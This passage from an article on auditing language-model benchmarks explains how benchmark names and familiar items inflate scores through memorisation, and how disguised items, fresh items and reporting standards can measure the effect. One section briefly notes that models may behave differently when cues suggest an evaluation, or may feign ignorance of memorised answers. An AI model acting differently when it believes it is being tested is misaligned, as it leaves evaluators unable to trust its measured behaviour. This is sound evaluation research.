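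With all the changes applied, these three models lost between 6.0 and 11.2 points. A fourth, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points (from 56.7% to 42.3%), but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. One would expect a larger fall on those tasks, so the figure doesn't show that Gemini relied on memory more than the others did.

Rewording the bug report lowered scores by 0 to 2 points, while replacing the names lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4. An auditor who had only paraphrased the tasks would have missed most of the effect, and would have found none for either OpenAI model. This is unsurprising, because a reworded report about Django still leads the model to Django's familiar files.

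The measured effects of reordering and rewriting may be too low. To save computing time, the researchers changed only files or code connected with the reference fix, so most of the repository kept its familiar form. Code that looks different from the code around it might also show the model where the bug is.

One task shows how much the familiar names helped the model. Django was overwriting a display method that the user had defined. In the original repository, the model searched for the method's usual name in the usual folder, found the right file and fixed the bug in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, it had to list directories, read tests and build a small example to confirm what the code did. It submitted the same fix after 217 actions.

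### What 110 newer tasks can show

As a control, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent bugs. The tasks were all newer than GPT-5.4-mini, the only model they tested on them. The model scored 17.27% both before and after the changes, so the difference-in-differences is the full 11.2 points it lost on SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues conclude that the changes don't make the tasks harder to solve.

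The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the model solved only 19 of the 110 tasks (17.27%). On SWE-bench Verified, it lost about 24% of the tasks it had been solving. Losing the same proportion of 19 would mean losing four or five tasks, or about 4 points. Chen and colleagues don't report how many results changed in each direction, but if the model lost five tasks and gained five others, the 95% interval would run from about −5.6 to 5.6 points. The control would then rule out a loss of 11 points but not one of 4. The low starting score also limits how far the score could fall, because the model can't lose tasks it already fails.

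The number of actions is probably better evidence, since it can rise even on tasks the model fails. With all the changes, GPT-5.4-mini's average rose 76% on SWE-bench Verified (from 11.3 to 19.8 actions) and 8% on the newer tasks (from 15.8 to 17.1). So the changes increased the model's searching much more in the old repositories than in the new ones.

But the repositories also differ. SWE-bench Verified draws on a few famous Python projects, and a large project has more names to work out than a small one. Among the newer tasks, the extra searching was greater in widely used, long-established projects. Familiarity with the project could explain this, even when the bug is new.

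As with the `edit_only` parameter, a model can be familiar with a famous repository without knowing the benchmark, because it can learn Django's file and class names from Django's own code. This knowledge is also useful to a company that works with Django, because its programmers use the real names. SchrodingerRepo counts the loss of this knowledge as a fall in performance, but the knowledge wouldn't make the score overstate how well the model would perform for that company.

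A better control would use new bugs from the same repositories. If renaming lowered the score by 11 points on old Django tasks and by 9 on Django bugs reported after the model's training ended, memory of the old tasks would account for at most about 2 points. The other 9 would reflect familiarity with Django and the harm from worse names. Adding new bugs from obscure projects of similar size would help separate those two causes.

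In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) remove a task if there are signs that the model trained on its repository and if the reference fix was still in the code when the model's training data ended. Removing these tasks lowered the top ten submissions' success rates on medium-difficulty SWE-bench Verified tasks by more than 20% of their original value. The drop shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025. This approach leaves the names and code intact, but the remaining tasks may be harder for other reasons, so it also needs a control for difficulty.

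### Disguised tables, old and new

After their memory tests for tabular data, Bordt and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a full difference-in-differences. In 2024 they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 five well-known datasets and five newer or less accessible ones, each in several forms. In the original form, they kept the data as published and named the dataset in the prompt. In the perturbed form, they kept the name but changed digits that didn't matter for the prediction, and obscured people's names and ID numbers. In the disguised form, they dropped the dataset's name, reworded the column names, recoded the categories and rounded the numbers.

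GPT-4's accuracy on the well-known datasets was as follows.

| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96% | 82% | 80% |
| Adult Income | 81% | 81% | 79% |
| OpenML Diabetes | 74% | 73% | 73% |
| Wine | 96% | 95% | 87% |
| Iris | 99% | 95% | 95% |

The average fell by about 6 points between the first column and the last. On the newer datasets, neither model's accuracy changed significantly, so the disguise was probably not just making the data harder to use.

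The Titanic results are the most informative about the effect of the dataset's name. Accuracy fell by 14 points when the rows no longer matched the published ones, although the prompt still named the dataset. Removing the name, along with the other changes, lowered accuracy by only 2 more points. Most of the advantage therefore came from recalling particular passengers, and the name helped little without the exact rows. On Wine, by contrast, most of the loss came at the last step. The removal of the name, the new column names or the rounding could be responsible, because they all changed together. Wine also has only 178 rows, so its figures are imprecise.

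The closest pair is Adult Income and ACS Income, a newer census dataset that other researchers built to resemble it. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 79% on Adult Income and from 78% to 77% on ACS Income. The difference-in-differences is 1 point, which could easily be due to chance. This fits the earlier memory tests, in which neither model could reproduce random rows of Adult Income.

Bordt and colleagues also tried a more extreme form, replacing the column names with X1, X2 and so on and rescaling the numbers so that a passenger's age no longer looked like an age. GPT-4's accuracy on Titanic fell from 80% in the disguised form to 65%. On ACS Income, a newer dataset that it hadn't memorised, its accuracy fell further, from 77% to 57%. The fall on ACS Income shows that this version also removed information the model needed, so the fall on Titanic can't be blamed entirely on lost memory.

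### When the familiar items fall less

If an alteration removes information but leaves the item recognisable, the difference-in-differences can be negative. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) altered programming problems by adding typos, deleting words or cutting off the end. They compared 20 old problems from the website LeetCode with 20 that appeared after the release of the five models they tested. At a noise level of 0.3, the models' accuracy fell by 5% of its original value on the old problems and 49% on the new ones.

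At noise levels above 0.7, the models solved the old problems in 13.6% of attempts and the new ones in none of 900 attempts. All five models solved one old problem whose text was cut off after "Given a signed 32-bit integ". They evidently recognised it as "Reverse Integer" and supplied the usual solution.

Each set has only 20 problems, and scores were lower on the new ones even without noise, so the exact percentages mean little. But the contrast is too large to ignore, and it shows that a model may need little text to recognise an item. When Sendyka and colleagues asked for the separate medians of two arrays, all five models instead gave the well-known solution for the single median of two sorted arrays.

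An auditor should therefore decide in advance which result would indicate memory. If the disguise hides where an item comes from but keeps everything needed to solve it, memory should make scores fall more on the public items than on the fresh ones. If the disguise removes necessary information but leaves enough for the model to recognise the item, memory should make scores on the public items fall less. A disguise that does some of both could produce no difference, even if the model has memorised the whole benchmark.

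### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Instructing the model not to use its memory would be much easier than changing the items, but it did not seem to work when Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o. They told the model to ignore any information from after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. The model was right for 97.6% of the quarters before that cutoff and 98.0% of those after it. For quarters after its training data actually ended, it was right 40% of the time.

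The 40% is a rough figure because GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023 and the study dates from 2025, leaving only a few quarters after the cutoff to test. The 98.0% is stronger evidence. Nobody forecasts growth that well, so the instruction didn't stop the model from using the answers it had memorised.

A lower score wouldn't have shown that the instruction worked either, because a model that forgets an outcome and a model that pretends not to know it can give the same answers, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tests similar instructions with nine models and 470 forecasting questions, and concludes that they fail. An instruction like "ignore anything you remember about CoNLL-2003" would have the further disadvantage of naming the benchmark.

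### Memory that survives rewording

A model may keep much of the advantage of having trained on a problem even when the problem is reworded well. Opoku and Banahene measured this by deliberately training four small open models on 100 GSM8K problems, repeating the training four times for each model, and comparing accuracy on those problems with accuracy on 100 others they had left out. On average, training on a problem raised accuracy by 25 points on its original wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen.

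Comparing original and paraphrased problems would have detected only the remaining 6 points and missed about 76% of the gain (interval 50% to 113%). In one of the four models, scores rose slightly more on the paraphrases than on the originals, so the comparison would have produced a difference with the wrong sign.

Opoku and Banahene trained one model on the multiple-choice questions in ARC-Challenge, each followed by the text of its correct answer. Rewording the questions but keeping the answer options hid the contamination completely, because accuracy rose by 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the reworded ones. When they reworded the options too, a gain of 24 points remained. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on the leaked problems in a concentrated dose. The share of the gain that remains after rewording could be quite different in a large model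 whose training data included a benchmark once or twice among trillions of words.

A small difference-in-differences therefore shows only that the particular cues the auditor changed had little effect. The model may still remember much of the benchmark. To look for this remaining memory, the auditor can compare the unaltered scores, P_original − F_original. That difference includes every kind of item recall, but also any difference in difficulty between the public and fresh items.

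GSM1k, the best-known example, is a set of new school maths problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Opoku and Banahene summarise the result as score drops of up to 8% for some families of models and almost none for others. If the new problems were simply harder, one would expect every family's score to drop, so the variation suggests that some families had an advantage on the old ones. The variation doesn't show whether those families had memorised the old problems or had been trained on many similar ones.

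### Private twins

A private twin is an unpublished set of fresh items that imitates a public benchmark. Bodner built four private datasets, three of which imitated public ones: requests to a kitchen assistant in place of CLINC150's general requests, invented software tools in place of MetaTool's real ones, and Scottish lease clauses in place of LEDGAR's contract clauses. The fourth contained support tickets from an invented research facility. Bodner then measured how eight changes to a prompt affected decision models on the public and private data.

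One change, adding a short description of each label, raised the accuracy of the main model, Jev 1.13, by an average of 2.3 points on the public data and 7.1 on the private data. The whole difference came from one of the four private sets, the invented tools, whose made-up names didn't explain what they did. Accuracy rose by 25.0 points on that set and by an average of only about 1.1 points on the other three, less than on the public data. The larger average gain on the private data therefore need not mean that the model remembered the public benchmarks and so gained little from having their labels described.

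In the unaltered comparison, only one model, Decider Flash, was significantly more accurate on public data than on private data (by 4.7 points, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 9.1). That is mildly reassuring about the others, but language models wrote and labelled the private items, and Bodner dropped items when no majority of the models agreed on a label. Dropping them may have made the remaining items easier, which would hide some of the effect of remembering the public data. The lease clauses were so easy that Jev got 99.8% of them right, which left almost no room for any change to improve its score.

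### Building fresh items under the same rules

For CoNLL-2003, an auditor would need news stories published after the model's training data ended and labelled under the original rules. The stories should have a similar mix of headlines, business reports and sports results to the original dataset, and a similar share of difficult cases. A set with few adjectives of nationality, for example, would provide little evidence of whether the model has memorized the rule for labelling them.

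News has changed a lot since 1996, so the auditor should also label some Reuters stories from that year that CoNLL-2003 doesn't include. These stories aren't strictly fresh, because they may be in the model's training data, but the auditor's new labels can't be. The stories are also much closer to the benchmark in language and subject matter than recent news is.

New annotators then need the original guidelines, some practice and any unwritten rules that the auditor has found. The auditor can check whether they apply the rules as the original annotators did by mixing in about 200 old sentences, without saying which they are, and comparing the new labels with the published ones. If the labels differ mostly on certain kinds of name, the annotators need more training on those before they label the rest.

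Small changes in labelling can otherwise distort the result. Suppose that 8% of the items are adjectives of nationality, and that a model labels them as MISC when it recognises the benchmark and as locations when it doesn't. On the public items, where MISC is the correct label, the cues raise the model's score by 8 points. If the new annotators have labelled the adjectives as locations, the same cues lower its score on the fresh items by 8 points. The difference-in-differences is then 8 − (−8) = 16 points, and the auditor would report strong item recall even though the model had memorised only the benchmark's rule for labelling these adjectives.

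Differences in difficulty are harder to detect because the obvious measure, the model's own score, also depends on its memory. *Excess Separability* (2026) matches groups of items within a benchmark using a method that would also work here. It measures an item's difficulty by the share of a panel of other models that answer it correctly, then resamples the items until the groups have the same distribution of difficulty. The panel's models must either be older than the benchmark or have training data that someone has checked. No useful language model is older than CoNLL-2003, so the auditor would need models with open training data or a panel of people.

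Without such matching, a comparison by date is hard to interpret. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1's forecasts for periods before and after its reported knowledge cutoff. GPT-4.1 scored 1.6 points higher on the earlier periods, with an interval from −5.3 to 8.5. But the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in how predictable the topics were, so the paper doesn't treat the interval as a limit on the effect of contamination. It adds that a stated cutoff isn't a list of the documents a model has seen, which is a good reason to leave several months between the cutoff and the first fresh item.

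Researchers who control a model's training can avoid the matching problem by keeping the items fixed and changing the model. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) uses versions of a small model, PIT-4B, that represent different years of training text, and checks whether scores on a benchmark's questions rise in versions from after its release. Because the benchmarks came out in different years, the paper can separate the effect of a benchmark's release from the model's general progress. It found no gain tied to release dates. This is useful evidence about PIT-4B, but almost nobody outside a company could run the same test on its commercial models.

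Even well-matched fresh items can't remove every advantage from training. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes cases in which the items are new but follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model can skip the intended reasoning. ARC-AGI's developers suspect this happened with the benchmark's first two versions. A model with this advantage does well on both public and fresh items, so neither comparison would reveal it. The auditor would need items that test the same skill in a different form, and would have to show that the new form was no harder.

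Fresh items can also stop being fresh once an auditor sends them to a company's servers, because the company may train its next model on them. Bodner kept the four private datasets unpublished but sent them to seven more services without checking whether those services train on what they receive. An auditor who plans to test later models should hold back part of the set from the start, chosen at random so that the two parts are about equally difficult.

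## Reading the results together and reporting them

Most effects in an audit have more than one possible explanation, but comparing results across public items, fresh items and guidelines narrows them down. In the table, a gain is the score with the right benchmark name minus the score with an invented one, except in rows that compare a name with no name.

| Pattern | Likeliest explanation | What else could produce it |
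|---|---|---|
| Gain on public items, none on fresh ones | Item recall | The new annotators applied different rules |
| Gain on public and fresh items, none with the guidelines in the prompt | Convention recall | The guidelines raise the score so high that the name can't add to it |
| Gain on public and fresh items, with or without the guidelines | Recall of rules that the guidelines leave out | The model ignores the guidelines, or the fresh items aren't really fresh |
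| Any name, including an invented one, beats no name by the same amount | General test effect | The extra line changed the form of the answers |
| No gain, although the model recognises the benchmark unaided | Undecided until the auditor removes the inferred cues | |
| No gain and no sign of recognition, and a wrong name changes nothing | The name has little effect in this prompt | The model ignores the first line |

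"None" and "no gain" here mean a narrow interval around zero. Two explanations can both be true. For example, a model that remembers the rules and some of the answers should gain on both sets of items, but more on the public ones.

### Fresh items in the worked example

In the hypothetical example, the model scored 4.5 points higher on 1,000 public items with the right name than with the invented one, and the guidelines reduced this gap to 0.5 points. Suppose the auditor now runs the same prompts on 1,000 fresh items labelled under the original rules. Without the guidelines, the model answers 75 items correctly only with the right name and 40 only with the invented one. With the guidelines, those counts are 29 and 25.

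| Items and prompt | Invented name | Right name | Effect of the name | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, no guidelines | 78.5% | 83.0% | 4.5 points | 2.4 to 6.6 |
| Public, guidelines | 84.0% | 84.5% | 0.5 points | −1.0 to 2.0 |
| Fresh, no guidelines | 77.0% | 80.5% | 3.5 points | 1.4 to 5.6 |
| Fresh, guidelines | 81.0% | 81.4% | 0.4 points | −1.0 to 1.8 |

The 3.5-point effect on the fresh items can't come from memorised answers, and the comparison with the invented name already controls for most of any general test effect. The remaining explanation is that the name cues the model to use the dataset's labelling rules. The guidelines control supports this, since adding the guidelines cuts the name's effect on the fresh items by 3.1 points, with an interval from about 0.6 to 5.6.

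Adding the guidelines also shrank the name's effect on the public items, but that result alone would not have been enough to show convention recall, because memorized answers could have caused it. If the model has memorized that "German" in the lamb sentence is MISC, that memory helps only when the guidelines don't supply the rule about adjectives. The model has no memorized answers for the fresh items, so the shrinkage there is much better evidence of convention recall.

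The results do not establish that the model recalled specific test items. The difference-in-differences is 4.5 − 3.5 = 1.0 point, with an interval from about −2.0 to 4.0, so remembered answers may have added nothing or several points. If the true difference is 1 point, the auditor would need about 18,000 items in each set for an 80% chance of detecting it, far more than CoNLL-2003's test set contains. A more practical test would be to check whether the dataset's name helps most on the public sentences that the model can complete word for word.

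This difference also measures only the item recall that the name triggers. With the invented name, the model scored 1.5 points higher on the public items than on the fresh ones (interval −2.1 to 5.1). It may have recalled some answers from the sentences alone, or the fresh items may be slightly harder. The auditor could reasonably report that naming CoNLL-2003 raised the score mainly by helping the model recall the dataset's labelling rules, and that the experiment was too small to tell whether the model also recalled answers.

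### Working with limited means

Few auditors can run every test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, treats what evaluators with few resources should do first as an open question. For identity cues, the comparison of names is the obvious place to start, because four versions of 1,000 items need only 4,000 short replies, and the items and reference labels already exist.

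An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies through an API can run that comparison, the completion tests and the source-identification test, but usually can't run dataset inference or search the training data. They therefore can't conclude that the benchmark was absent from training, however many recall tests the model fails.

*Benchmark Contamination* proposes a disclosure form that suits this situation. Whoever fills it in can answer "unknown" and is asked to give the reason: nobody outside the company could verify the answer, the evaluator didn't check, or someone is keeping the answer confidential. Readers can then tell an unavoidable gap from a skipped test. The paper also points out that an outsider can measure the effect of altering items without access to the training data.

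If the guidelines are missing, the auditor loses both the guidelines control and the instructions for labelling fresh items. New annotators could try to infer the rules from the training split, but any rule they got wrong would distort the comparison. Without guidelines, the auditor can't conclude that remembered rules explain the whole gain, or report how well the model does when told the rules. If the benchmark's owners have held back some labelled items, a gain on those would still be evidence that item recall isn't the only explanation. The auditor can also still use the wrong-name prompt.

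Without fresh items, the auditor can't separate item recall from convention recall. Dividing the public items by type is a partial substitute. For example, 200 of the 1,000 items might depend on a rule that differs between benchmarks, while the other 800 are names that every scheme labels the same way.

| Public items | Right only with the right name | Right only with the invented name | Effect of the name |
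|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with disputed labels | 52 | 12 | 20.0 points |
| 800 with undisputed labels | 28 | 23 | 0.6 points |

This split favours convention recall over remembered answers, which should help with undisputed names too. But the model probably makes fewer mistakes on those names, so remembering the answers could correct fewer of them. This makes the argument weaker than one based on fresh items.

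The auditor could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, what label the published dataset gives a word. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) used this kind of test on a life-science benchmark where a model predicts how far biomedical pairings have advanced in clinical development. The model could often predict the outcome from a pair's identity, without the file of evidence. That might reflect knowledge of biology or memory of the recorded outcome, so the researchers asked the model for the recorded outcome and let it answer "UNKNOWN".

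On the 238 pairs for which the model gave a substantive answer, its recall was right 83.6% of the time and its predictions 84.9%. The two answers agreed on 93.7% of the pairs. Memory could explain this agreement, but so could knowledge of biology, which might let the model guess the record and then make the same prediction. The model's reports of recognising a pair also had no clear association with its predictions. *Identity or Evidence?* acknowledges that unpublished outcomes, or outcomes from after training, would make a better test, but it had none because every outcome came from one undated snapshot from 2023.

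### What reporting standards ask for

No reporting standard from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask evaluators to disclose benchmark-identity cues. Several ask for the prompt, which would let a careful reader find the cues, and some have a section where evaluators could report the results of a comparison of names.

The NAAIMES guide comes close to covering benchmark-identity cues. It recommends keeping the full inputs, outputs and prompt templates, and reporting uncertainty. It warns that models trained on a benchmark's contents or formats may score higher than they would on unseen data, and that behaviour may change when cues in the input suggest an evaluation. If a model mentions that it is being tested, evaluators should report this. However, the guide does not address cues that identify the benchmark, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still put "CoNLL-2003" in every prompt without commenting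 on it. The guide builds on a voluntary US draft that, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until the end of March 2026.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) offer a longer checklist based on a review of 52 papers. It includes checks for contamination and evaluation awareness, tests of how much the prompt's wording matters, and a record of the settings actually used. They also built a tool that applies part of their framework to published scores. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one field from a minimal set needed to rerun the test.

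Even that minimal set doesn't include the prompt. For ordinary benchmarks, it contains only the temperature (how random the model's choices are) and the maximum reply length. The database has a field for the prompt template, but a score can pass the reproducibility check with that field empty. The absence of a warning next to a score therefore doesn't mean that anyone has published the prompt.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Evaluators following it provide an example item with a response, a sufficiently detailed account of how they got the model to perform, and results from alternative test conditions. A run without the benchmark's name would fit well among those conditions. *EvalCards* (2025), a shorter template, has one column for scores without worked examples and another for "alternative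 prompting", but readers can't tell from a column heading alone which cues changed.

One line of the form in *Benchmark Contamination*, on new items that follow a pattern the model knows from training, is the closest match in structure to identity cues. To mark this problem as controlled, evaluators must choose their alterations before scoring, then publish the scores on the original and altered items with intervals. The same requirement would work for identity cues. But the form deliberately leaves out evaluation awareness, because knowing about a test gives the model no information about the answers. A benchmark's name is harder to classify, since it contains no answer but may lead the model to recall one.

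People may not disclose information even when they are required to. Two coders applied the categories in *Benchmark Contamination* to 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 5% fully reported on direct contamination, and none covered all five types on the form. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that about 75% of papers in that field described their prompts at least partly, while 16% gave the exact model version.

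A partial description of the prompt isn't enough, because small details can have a large effect on accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that moving the instruction to the other side of the input changed accuracy by up to 47 points, more than any change of model in the study. It recommends printing the template verbatim, publishing the exact scoring rule, and reporting the spread over a fixed set of prompt variants.

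Some standards use "identity" in a different sense. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) defines disclosing a benchmark's identity as giving its release and the subset of items. Naming SWE-bench Verified without a release identifier earns only partial credit. These details help someone repeat the test, but they don't establish whether the model also received the benchmark's name.

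Benchmark audits also look for faults other than identity cues. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some prompts still omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. An audit of cues therefore can't use SWE-bench Pro as an example of a test that gives every model all the requirements.

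*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates 158 benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room for improvement remains, and how widely the developers of capable models use them. None of these measures concerns the prompt. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Familiarity with a format could contribute to this, but so could ordinary skill at answering in that format, and we can't distinguish the two from rankings.

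### What the report should contain

Since no standard has a section for identity cues, an auditor has to add one. For the worked example, it could look like this:

| Entry | What to report |
|---|---|
| Rendered prompts | One complete prompt for each condition, including any system message and worked examples, with all the others in a file |
| Stated cues | The benchmark's name, in the first line of the right-name prompts only |
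| Inferred cues | The four labels in every prompt, and 1996 Reuters text in the public items |
| Versions | The exact model, the dates of the runs, the dataset release and the scoring rule |
| Scores by condition | All four versions of the first line, with the guidelines and fresh-item results |
| Uncertainty | The interval for each effect, the number of items, and the counts of items that changed in each direction |
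| Unreadable replies | The rate for each condition |
| Memory and recognition | The tests tried, including failures, and how often the model identified the source |
| Presence in training data | Unknown, because only the developer could verify it |
| Headline score | The score, the claim it supports, and when the auditor chose it |

The paired formula is enough for calculating intervals when comparing two prompts. Auditors with results for many language models could consider the statistical models in a 2026 NIST report. These often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty in tests with 22 language models and three benchmarks.

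Which score to headline depends on what the auditor wants to claim. For a claim about how well the model would label new text under CoNLL-2003's rules, the best choice in the example is 81.0% (interval 78.6% to 83.4%). That score comes from prompts that included the annotators' guidelines and an invented benchmark name, on fresh items whose answers the model couldn't have remembered. For a claim about performance on users' own text, the auditor should choose the no-name score, preferably measured on samples of that text. The 83.0% from the right-name prompt is still worth reporting so that readers can compare it with older scores from prompts that named the benchmark.

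As with the wordings, the auditor should make this choice before running the tests, because the worked example produced ten scores between 75.0% and 84.5%. Publishing all ten lets readers who care about a different claim use the score that fits it.
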